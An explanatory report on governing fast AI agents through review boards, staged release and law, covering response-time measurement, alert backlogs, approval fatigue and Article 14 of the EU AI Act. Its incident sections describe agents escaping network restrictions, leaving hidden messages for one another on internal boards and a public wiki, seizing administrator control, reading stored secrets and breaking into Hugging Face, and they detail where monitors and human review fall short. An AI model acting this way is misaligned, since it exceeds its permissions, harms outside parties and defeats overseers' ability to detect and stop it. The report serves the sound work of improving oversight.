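# Overseeing fast AI agents through slower review boards, staged release and law

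## How slow institutions govern faster systems

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code or making payments, without a person directing each step. Suppose an online shop has an agent that pays a refund every ten seconds, day and night, and the board responsible for it meets every four weeks. The agent makes about 240,000 payments between meetings. If it misreads the returns policy the day after a meeting, it can repeat the mistake for almost four weeks before the board discusses it.

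Review boards, release processes and law provide most of the oversight of fast AI agents, and all three are slow. A review board decides which uses of a system an organisation will allow, and on what terms. A release process is the series of tests and decisions that a new system, or a new permission for an old one, has to pass before it reaches users, and it takes weeks. Law sets duties, gives regulators their powers and settles who pays for damage, and it takes years. The European Union's AI Act was proposed in April 2021 and came into force in August 2024. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), lawmakers have since postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

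Agents also change what a reviewer has to look at. A conventional AI product gives an answer, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent takes many actions in sequence, and the problem can lie in how they combine. Gardhouse and colleagues open with an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office vending machine for a month. Claude found drinks that people wanted and adjusted its stock to suit them. But it also gave steep discounts to employees who asked and repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost, and the shop lost money. A reviewer checking each sale separately could easily have approved most of them.

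### Feedback and delay

Oversight means the arrangements that let people find out what an agent is doing, judge it, and change or stop it. An engineer would recognise this as a feedback loop, which involves observing a system, comparing what it does with what it should do, and correcting the difference. The textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) gives the steam engine's centrifugal governor as an early example. Metal balls spin with the engine's shaft. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and a linkage closes the throttle. When the engine slows, the balls fall back and the throttle opens.

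The governor works because it responds to the engine's current speed. Feedback based on old readings can do harm. *Control Theory Tutorial* demonstrates this with a system that settles smoothly at its target until its corrections are based on past readings. A small lag makes the system overshoot and oscillate before it settles, and a larger lag makes it unstable.

In the simplest model of delayed correction, an error x is corrected in proportion to its size τ days ago, so dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ), where k is the strength of the correction. The error fades smoothly while kτ stays below about 0.37. Between there and about 1.57 (π/2) it overshoots but settles, and above that the swings keep growing. So a review board with old information has to correct gently or get newer information. A board won't follow this equation exactly, but it can overcorrect in a similar way. For example, it might suspend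 an agent in March over a fault in the January logs that engineers repaired in February. In May it might then loosen the rules because the April logs showed no faults, even though the agent was off that month.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people can fail to control a machine they are able to stop, because they may react too late. A driver with working brakes still hits the wall if he reacts too slowly. The owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output may go bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener added that people in charge of a fast machine need information about what it is doing as well as a working off switch. He compared them with a patient who has locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he receives no signal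 about his body's position.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests bypassed network restrictions, passed messages between runs that should have stayed separate, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its significance only in July, during an audit.

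### Before, during and after the action

Before an agent acts, people can refuse it a task, withhold a permission or set a limit. While it runs, they can watch it and pause it. Afterwards, they can investigate, compensate whoever lost out and change the rules, but by then they can only alter later actions. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as requiring people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt it while that still changes the outcome. Under this definition, even a thorough audit does not count as control if it happens after the action.

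The phrase "human oversight" also covers two different jobs. In one, a person approves each action and the agent waits. Delay then costs money but does no damage, because nothing happens until the person answers. For the refund agent, reviewing 8,640 refunds a day at one minute each would take 144 hours, or eighteen clerks on eight-hour shifts, so the shop would gain little from using the agent. In the other job, a person supervises a running system and steps in when something looks wrong. One supervisor can cover thousands of actions that way, but the agent keeps acting during the response time, which is the time from a harmful action until someone or something stops the agent.

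Organisations can believe they are approving an AI system's actions when they are only loosely supervising them. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026), a critique of rule-based AI governance, describes an illustrative case from 2025 in which people picked the targets of a cyber operation and approved its escalation, while AI agents decided how to probe the defences and which weaknesses to exploit. The people saw summaries, and although they had approved the operation, they had approved very little of what the agents did.

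### Two gaps

People who complain that AI moves too fast may mean that agents act faster than anyone can respond, which can be called the response gap, or that developers improve AI faster than institutions can write rules for it, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. A faster off switch would help with the first problem but not the second. Even if every laboratory stopped training new models tomorrow, the refund agent would still make 8,640 payments a day. Making every agent wait for a clerk's signature would not stop next year's models from outpacing this year's statute. *Delegation Without Living Governance* conflates the two problems, arguing both that agents decide in milliseconds and that a rule from 2024 cannot anticipate a decision in 2026.

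The collection *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) is subtitled "The Pacing Problem". In his chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant argues that law has if anything been slowing down while technology speeds up, because legislatures deadlock, regulation becomes rigid and court cases move slowly. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful rules. In one of his examples, the US Congress tied clean-air requirements to an ozone standard without providing for changes to that standard, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. The pace of invention had little to do with this failure, since Congress could have foreseen a change it had itself ordered.

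An older argument explains why faster legislatures would not be enough. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, set it out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* gives his best-known version of this point: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Much of that later difficulty comes from people. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, points to the groups that form around a technology and acquire an interest in its continuing.

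The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that drew on more than 100 experts, restates both ideas for AI. According to the report, the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. It also notes that some current rules decide which models need extra precautions by the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers can now also raise a model's abilities by giving it more computing power while it works on an answer, which a training threshold does not measure. The report's "evidence dilemma" is close to Collingridge's, in that policymakers who act early may entrench a useless rule, but waiting for proof leaves people exposed.

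Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 the company could not tell what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. So it backed laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, expecting the disclosures to show later lawmakers what to regulate. He now wants mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, and he worries that policymakers' early steps are at least a year behind the technology. Amodei has a commercial stake in these laws, but requiring disclosure first and adding prohibitions once the harms are clearer is a reasonable way through Collingridge's dilemma, provided the prohibitions come before the technology is too entrenched to change.

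### Governing by conditions

Slow institutions often govern fast systems. A stock exchange's rule-makers may take months to change a rule, and they never see most of the trades it covers. They decide who may trade, what counts as a valid order and how far prices may fall before trading halts, and the exchange's computers apply those decisions to every order. Steam engines with governors worked in a similar way, since an engineer could take time to choose the speed and the governor then maintained it automatically.

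The board in charge of the refund agent could likewise set a limit that stops the agent automatically. Suppose refunds average €25 and normally total €216,000 a day, and the board sets the limit at €250,000 a day. If a fault doubled every payment from midnight, the agent would stop just before two in the afternoon without anyone intervening. A misreading that added a tenth to each day's total would stay under the limit and cost the shop about €600,000 over four weeks. Only a person looking at the trend is likely to catch that. The board could do so at a monthly meeting, but a weekly check would cut the loss to about €150,000.

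This approach assumes that somebody can describe the harm beforehand. *Delegation Without Living Governance* rejects it for that reason and argues for oversight that adapts continuously while a system runs. The objection is too broad, because a cap on daily payments covers every decision to pay money out, including those nobody imagined. It does hold for harms that no one has thought to measure. For example, the refund agent could leak customers' addresses all month without changing the daily payment total.

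A condition also has to be enforceable without the agent's cooperation. OpenAI's agents got round its network restrictions. The company then rebuilt the service involved and deleted the board where the agents left one another messages, but Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the agents set up another within days of the evaluations restarting. A €250,000 spending limit should therefore be built into the payment system, where the agent cannot edit it, because an instruction relies on the agent to comply.

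Boards will get some conditions wrong, so they need time to find and correct them. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge favoured technologies in which people can discover and fix a mistaken decision quickly, and in which the mistake has little effect on the final result. He warned against large units, long lead times and heavy capital costs, which make a wrong decision slow and expensive to undo. A company that puts all its payments through one agent has built a large unit of this kind, and several agents with separate budgets would be easier to correct. Boards also have less time to correct mistakes as AI takes over more of the work of building AI.

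Some actions leave no time for correction. The shop can ask a customer to return a refund, but it cannot recall a leaked customer list or restore records whose only copy the agent has deleted. Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that control over an irreversible decision exists only before its effects become final. In a passage reproduced in the LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences"*, Wiener similarly argues that people who start a machine too fast and irrevocable to interrupt had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they want. Few boards can be that sure of an agent, so it has to wait for a person's approval before taking such actions.

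## Measuring how long it takes to notice and stop an agent

When people can undo what an agent does, the damage depends largely on how long the agent carries on before someone stops it. An organisation can measure this response time and break it into parts to see how long each one takes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, divides it into three delays. Detection runs from the agent's action to the first alert, review from the alert until a person starts looking at it, and stopping from then until the agent can do no more harm.

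Pistillo and colleagues' example happened at OpenAI on Sunday 20 September 2026. An agent in a training run sent questions to a public chatbot, though it should have had no access to the live internet. According to OpenAI's account, which they quote, monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that. These times add up to 168 minutes. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish news article, gives OpenAI's clock times. The agent acted at 09:50, the alert came at 10:02, a reviewer acknowledged it at 10:05, and the run stopped at 12:34, 164 minutes after the agent acted.

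The reviewer was quick, and nine-tenths of the response time came afterwards. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run should have stopped automatically. When it didn't, staff were confused about whether it should have, and eventually someone ended it by hand. The agent sent the chatbot another 18 questions in the meantime. That is little damage for 164 minutes, but OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the internet, and it paused all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models while it checked the repair. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that OpenAI's security upgrades after an earlier, much larger incident had proved insufficient.

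The useful measure of response time runs from the harmful action, which investigators often have to date afterwards from logs, to the moment the agent can no longer act. An organisation can make its response time look short by choosing other start and end points. For instance, a team that counts from the alert to the reviewer's acknowledgement would record three minutes for the September case.

Detection takes time partly because most monitoring software reads what an agent has already done. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who use its models, explains that the agent does not wait while the software reviews its actions. The software can stop a conversation, but it can also miss problems, so OpenAI advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. Pistillo and colleagues infer from public documents that some monitors read an agent's whole conversation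 within about 30 minutes after it ends. Alerts from such monitors come later when tasks are longer. If an agent did something harmful one hour into an eight-hour task, the alert might come seven and a half hours later.

### Exposure

Exposure is the harm an agent can do within the response time. In the simplest case,

exposure = actions per minute × harm per action × response time.

A larger retailer than the shop with the €25 refunds might run a refund agent day and night, paying 20 refunds a minute at $60 each. A fault that made every refund wrong would cost it $1,200 a minute. If detection, review and stopping took the same 168 minutes as at OpenAI, the retailer would lose $201,600, with $18,000 lost during detection, $3,600 during review and $180,000 during stopping. With a monitor that raised alerts instantly, it would still lose $183,600.

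Suppose the retailer's board decides it can tolerate a loss of $20,000 from any one fault. At $1,200 a minute, that leaves 16 minutes and 40 seconds for the whole response, including the time it takes someone to wake up and log in. The board could allow more time by slowing the agent to two refunds a minute. The agent would then do only a tenth of the work, and the time allowed would grow to 167 minutes, still just short of OpenAI's 168.

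Oversight is fast enough only if the response time is shorter than the time the agent takes to cause intolerable or irreversible harm. The formula gives that time directly when the harm builds up at a steady rate, as it does with the refunds, but many faults are less regular.

A partial fault costs less per minute but is harder to see. If only one refund in twenty is wrong, the retailer loses $60 a minute and has about five and a half hours before its losses reach $20,000. But the daily totals would look almost normal, and if nobody noticed for ten days, the retailer would lose $864,000, more than four times the loss in the dramatic case.

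Harm can also accelerate. Suppose customers discover that the agent will refund anything and tell their friends, so that losses start at $1,200 a minute and the rate doubles every half hour. After 168 minutes the retailer has lost about $2.5 million, roughly twelve times what it would have lost at a constant rate. The tolerable response time only falls from 17 minutes to 14, because the rate has grown little by then. Responding within that limit therefore gives some protection against faults that spread, but a team that usually takes three hours could lose far more than it planned for.

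Multiplying by minutes is a poor way to estimate some harms. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. The damage depends on whether anyone copied the data, which could have happened in the first minute.

An average response time can also mislead. If the retailer's staff respond in ten minutes by day and five hours by night, the average is about two and a half hours, which is far from both. The exposure is $12,000 by day and $360,000 by night, so the board should plan for the night figure.

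### Backlogs

The review delay was only three minutes in September because one alert arrived and somebody was free to read it. In a serious incident, thousands may arrive together. Pistillo and colleagues consider a case with 5,000 alerts and a team that can handle about 50 a week, the number Anthropic reports its staff reviewing. Reviewing them all would take 100 weeks, or nearly two years. If the team took the alerts in random order, the most important one would wait about a year on average. Meanwhile, the agents would keep acting and generate new alerts.

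No company would keep to 50 a week during an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could speed up, but doubt that this would be enough. A team working twenty times faster would still need five weeks. A backlog grows whenever alerts arrive faster than people resolve them, and software can multiply its alerts in seconds, while a company may take months to hire and train another reviewer.

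False alarms use up much of the reviewers' capacity even in quiet periods. The refund agent makes 28,800 payments a day. Suppose that one in 10,000 is wrong, and that the monitor catches 99% of the wrong ones but also flags 1% of the correct ones. On a typical day it would flag about three wrong refunds and 288 correct ones. A reviewer would find an error in only about one alert in a hundred, and might start to skim. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, computer security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. The same authors say that 71% of professionals in security operations centres report burnout. The retailer could save review time by making its monitor less sensitive, but it would then take longer to detect some real faults.

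Grouping alerts by cause helps a great deal. If a fault made every refund wrong and the monitor flagged each one, the retailer would have 3,360 alerts after 168 minutes, all with the same cause, which a clerk could probably find by opening five. The sudden surge is also a warning, and the clerk doesn't need to finish the queue before stopping the agent. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments could also treat such surges as a sign that a company's reviewers can no longer cope.

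Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring agents according to their risk, so that an agent checking loan applications gets far more scrutiny than one summarising meetings. They complain that engineering budgets usually determine the level of monitoring instead. They also report that Anthropic cut the computing cost of one of its monitoring systems from 23% of the cost of running the model to about 1%, by giving all traffic a light check and reserving the expensive analysis for whatever looked risky. This kind of sorting shortens the wait for serious cases, but it makes human reviewers dependent on the sorting software, because they will probably never see a case that it ranked as harmless.

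### How much people review

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published enough to estimate what share of their own agents' work reaches a person. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI ran its monitor for five months over tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of what its internal coding agents did. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to safety and security staff. Many of those conversations came from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. No alerts reached the highest severity level. If "tens of millions" means between 10 million and 100 million, people saw 0.001% to 0.01% of the records, the same range that Pistillo and colleagues give.

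At Anthropic, people read an even smaller share of agent transcripts. Its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. From these figures, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that Anthropic's agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people then read about 50 of them, which is one in 2,000 of those flagged and between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time.

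The two companies' figures cover different periods and kinds of work, so the gap between the percentages doesn't show that OpenAI is more careful. The absolute numbers are close, since 1,000 alerts in five months is about 46 a week. Each company seems to send a few dozen cases a week to people, however much its agents produce.

Reviewing 50 cases a week, though a tiny share of the total, could be enough if the monitors reliably picked out the dangerous runs, but reading ten times as many would hardly help if they didn't. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they had not. This is some evidence that the monitor works, but employees can only report what they notice, so it is weak evidence about the failures that both would miss. A better measure is the proportion of harmful runs that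 reach a person in time, which a company can estimate by planting known errors among real work.

The speed of human review matters as much as the amount. Anthropic says that people almost always review a transcript within a week of the agent's work, and within a few days when a model is new. That is soon enough to learn how a model tends to behave, but far too slow to stop a fault in progress, since the refund agent could lose $12.1 million in a week. Companies also have a reason to reduce human review, because agents sit idle while they wait for it. Anthropic found that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Pistillo and colleagues warn that long queues may lead companies to let AI agents resolve the alerts themselves.

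### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the agents in an isolated environment and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. OpenAI's August technical report gives unusually precise dates, so readers can see how long each stage took.

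The trouble began about two months before the break-in, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a message for other agents on a shared internal service. Other agents found the message and replied, and by 26 May some of them had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw signs of both the messaging and the internet access in late May.

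On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' heavy use crashed the service, and on 5 July another alert led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI then took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and repaired the weaknesses it had found. It restarted the evaluations on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board, or did not understand what it meant, even though colleagues had seen it in May and again in June.

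The agents were back on the internet on 8 July. They broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and continued until 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's disclosure, which described "tens of thousands of automated actions". In an independent review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI models, counted the agents' messages to each other. Redwood Research puts the total at over 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, an average of roughly nine a minute. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need 24 working days to read them.

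Hugging Face detected and contained the attack itself before OpenAI had found any evidence of an escape, according to Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI got in touch as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any of its data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI discovered its own agents were responsible about a week after the breach.

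That discovery was partly luck. OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July because agents were behaving oddly inside OpenAI's own network, but nobody yet connected this with Hugging Face. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, a category that covers passwords and access keys. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, and on 21 July OpenAI announced its part in the attack. It reported that the whole family of research models had been shut down by 23 July, then found a little-used version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

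| Delay | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| First message between agents (12 May) to staff noticing (late May) | About two weeks | Technical: OpenAI reports no automatic alert |
| Staff noticing to the 5 July response, whose leaders still lacked the full picture | Over five weeks | Organisational: the warning did not reach them |
| Alert on 27 June to the service going offline on 5 July | 8 days | Organisational: on-call staff advised against stopping the run |
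| Break-in at Hugging Face (11 July) to OpenAI's alert (19 July) | 8 days 7 hours | Both: suitable monitors existed, but OpenAI did not run them on these tests |
| Alert on 19 July to responders starting to stop the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes | Unclear: OpenAI does not separate review from stopping |
| Responders starting to stop the runs to the last model version shutting down (29 July) | 10 days | Technical: staff had to find every version |

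OpenAI already had much of the technology it needed during the eight days after the break-in. It used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes down as it works, on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI found that its monitoring system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be a little generous because it is for the system OpenAI was running in late August, which it had revised and expanded since the incident. The July version might have done worse.

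An alarm a day earlier would have prevented the breach only if someone had acted on it. If responders had reacted as quickly as they did on 19 July, they would have begun stopping the runs most of a day before the breach. But if they had made the same decision as on 27 June, they would have investigated the alert and let the runs continue. Better detection could not have corrected that decision. OpenAI has since told responders to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

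OpenAI has partly explained why the warning from May led to no action. Another group of its agents had been writing messages to one another on a public wiki since 24 May. SiliconANGLE reports that a moderator of the wiki noticed in June and began deleting the pages. Visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day, four weeks after it began. OpenAI later said it had filed the episode under research because it had historically treated misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, largely as a research question for its publications. If the team that saw the message board in late May thought of it the same way, they may have considered it an interesting finding to write up and seen no reason to alert security.

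Most of what is public about these decisions comes from OpenAI. The outside reviewers studied how the agents behaved, and METR (2026) states that the review did not cover OpenAI's investigation or planned fixes. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of the models. The dates are probably accurate, since Hugging Face's records overlap with some of them. But no independent party has established who knew what in May and June, or why the on-call staff let the run continue. Covino and colleagues want Congress to ask whether OpenAI had rules for escalating such incidents and whether its staff followed them.

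Weekend staffing may also have slowed the responses, although OpenAI does not blame it. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July, 19 July and 20 September all came on weekends, the one on 19 July at 5:03 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco. Four dates could be a coincidence. Still, agents also run on weekends, so a company that has timed its response only on weekday afternoons doesn't know how long it would take at other times.

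OpenAI got faster at noticing incidents. It took more than eight days to raise an alert after the break-in at Hugging Face and 12 minutes in the September case, although the comparison is rough because the two events were very different. The time it took to stop agents improved much less. In July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. In September, it took two and a half hours to end a single run that a person had already begun to review.

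## Choosing which decisions wait for a person

If reviewers had to approve every action a busy agent took, the work could use up all their time. An organisation therefore has to choose which decisions are worth delaying for review, and it can make many of those choices before the agent starts work.

### Seven control points

A control point is a moment when an institution can approve, refuse, limit or stop what an agent does. Most agents pass through seven of them.

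| Control point | What an institution can still refuse |
|---|---|
| Training | The training run itself, its size, and the tools and networks the model can reach while it learns |
| Internal deployment (the developer's own use of the system) | Access to the company's code, computers and other agents |
| Grant of credentials and tools | Each password, account and power to pay, delete or send |
| Public release | Access for outsiders, or particular features |
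| Expansion | More users, a larger budget or a new task, while the existing work continues |
| Update | A new model version, new instructions or a new tool, while the old version stays in use |
| Retirement | Any further running, including by forgotten copies and unused accounts |

The developer of a model controls its training, internal deployment and public release. A retailer that rents the model controls none of these, so its first choice is which credentials to give the agent. That choice matters because an agent without credentials for the payment system cannot pay anyone, however capable it is.

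A board that reviews only public releases gets involved late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before there was any release to review. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and they want companies to record the earlier ones too, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor.

The later control points are easy to miss. A supplier may replace the model behind an agent overnight, and an agent that adjusts to its own results can drift without any update. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements if nobody can trace how their behaviour drifts. An agent's retirement also needs checking, because a forgotten version can keep running, as one of OpenAI's did in July.

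### Four questions for sorting actions

Once an agent has its credentials, the organisation still has to decide which of its everyday actions should wait. Four questions do most of the sorting:

1. Can anyone undo the action?
2. How large is the harm if it is wrong?
3. How often does it occur?
4. Would anyone notice an error?

An action should wait for a person if nobody can undo it and the harm is large, however rare the action is. For other actions, the organisation can compare the likely harm with the effort of checking. The fourth question matters because people can reverse only the mistakes they find.

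An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly proposes a similar division. Most of an agent's work follows "fast paths" that people have authorised in advance, while a few "slow paths" wait for a decision. Its examples of slow paths include any action that affects outside systems or users. That is too broad for an agent whose job is to pay customers, because it would cover every refund. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* relies more on reversibility. Its coding agent can read files and edit those in the user's project without a check, because the user can review the edits with version control. Most commands that reach beyond the project are checked first.

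The retailer's refund agent, which pays 1,200 refunds an hour averaging $60, might sort like this:

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Harm of one error | How often | Would anyone notice? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying an ordinary refund | Usually | About $60 | 1,188 an hour | Customers rarely report being overpaid | Goes ahead, and a clerk checks a sample later |
| Paying one of the largest 1% | Sometimes | Hundreds of dollars | 12 an hour | Perhaps at the month's end | Waits for a clerk |
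| Refusing a refund | Yes | About $60 and an angry customer | Often | Yes, the customer complains | Goes ahead, with an appeal to a person |
| Deleting payment records | Only from a backup | Large | Rarely | Perhaps at the next audit | The agent has no power to do it |
| Sending customer data outside the company | No | Very large | Almost never | Perhaps never | The agent has no power to do it |

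Checking all 1,200 refunds an hour at two minutes each would take 40 reviewers working at once. Since the agent runs day and night, the retailer would need about 168 full-time staff. Checking only the largest 1% would take one person 24 minutes per hour.

The cheaper arrangement leaves most of the money unchecked. If the largest refunds average $600, they account for only a tenth of the $72,000 the agent pays out each hour. The same clerk could spend another 24 minutes each hour checking 12 ordinary refunds picked at random. If one refund in twenty were wrong, the first hour's sample would have a 46% chance of including at least one error. By the time losses reached $20,000, after about five and a half hours, the chance of having sampled at least one would be 97%. The clerk would still have to recognise the error, which people checking a machine's work often fail to do.

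### What happens to people who approve

People who approve many similar requests may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's recommendations, can affect even people who aren't tired.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a coding study of 1,053 paid professional testers recruited by a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

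Anthropic was promoting that automated check, so it had a reason to want this result. The testers also worked in a mock environment, and developers may take more care with their own files. Still, a fall from 17% to 5% over a session is consistent with fatigue.

Records of real use are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but most requests are probably harmless and deserve approval. It is more worrying that, as of June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't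 make clear what the command would do.

People approve bad requests even when they have few requests to review, so fatigue cannot be the whole explanation. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They spent about eight seconds on each and allowed 40% of the actions that went too far. Some of these were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everyone allowed. Excluding that call, they allowed 32%.

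A second group of 35 did worse. They wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time. Perhaps they assumed that their rules had already filtered out the bad requests. The study can't show whether this was the reason, because the groups' arrangements differed in several ways and Yan added people to the second group after random assignment had ended. But it does show that choosing "ask" in advance leaves most of the decision for later.

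Experience makes reviewers less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The AI system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, and the results may not carry over to a real clinic.

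As people gain experience with an agent, they often approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt more while it is working. The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's early 2026 study of Claude Code, says that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News puts the figure at over 40% for people who have used it for 750 sessions, and reports that new users interrupt the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. This approach suits code, which a developer can usually restore, but an interruption comes too late for an email that the agent has already sent.

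*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that asking for approval more often can make a system less safe, because reviewers get tired. It compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. In the second, a dangerous request can arrive after hundreds of routine ones, when the reviewer is used to clicking "approve". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

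Asking less often is only part of the remedy, since even the fresh testers in Anthropic's study missed five out of six dangerous commands. People also need requests they can judge. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and survey work with software practitioners, suggests that a request should show whether the user can recover from the action.

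A low catch rate also makes checking refunds less worthwhile for the retailer. If a clerk costs $30 an hour, a two-minute check costs $1. A clerk who caught every error would save the retailer money if more than one refund in 60 were wrong. If clerks caught only 13.6% of errors, as the testers did, about one refund in eight would have to be wrong before the checks paid for themselves.

### What Article 14 requires

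The best-known legal rule on this subject is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers only the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
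- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- stop it safely

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation using the system acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

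Merely having a person present does not satisfy the Article. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites the Commission's draft guidelines on classifying systems as high-risk, under which a company cannot avoid that classification by adding a reviewer who cannot overturn the output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must also assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority to carry it out.

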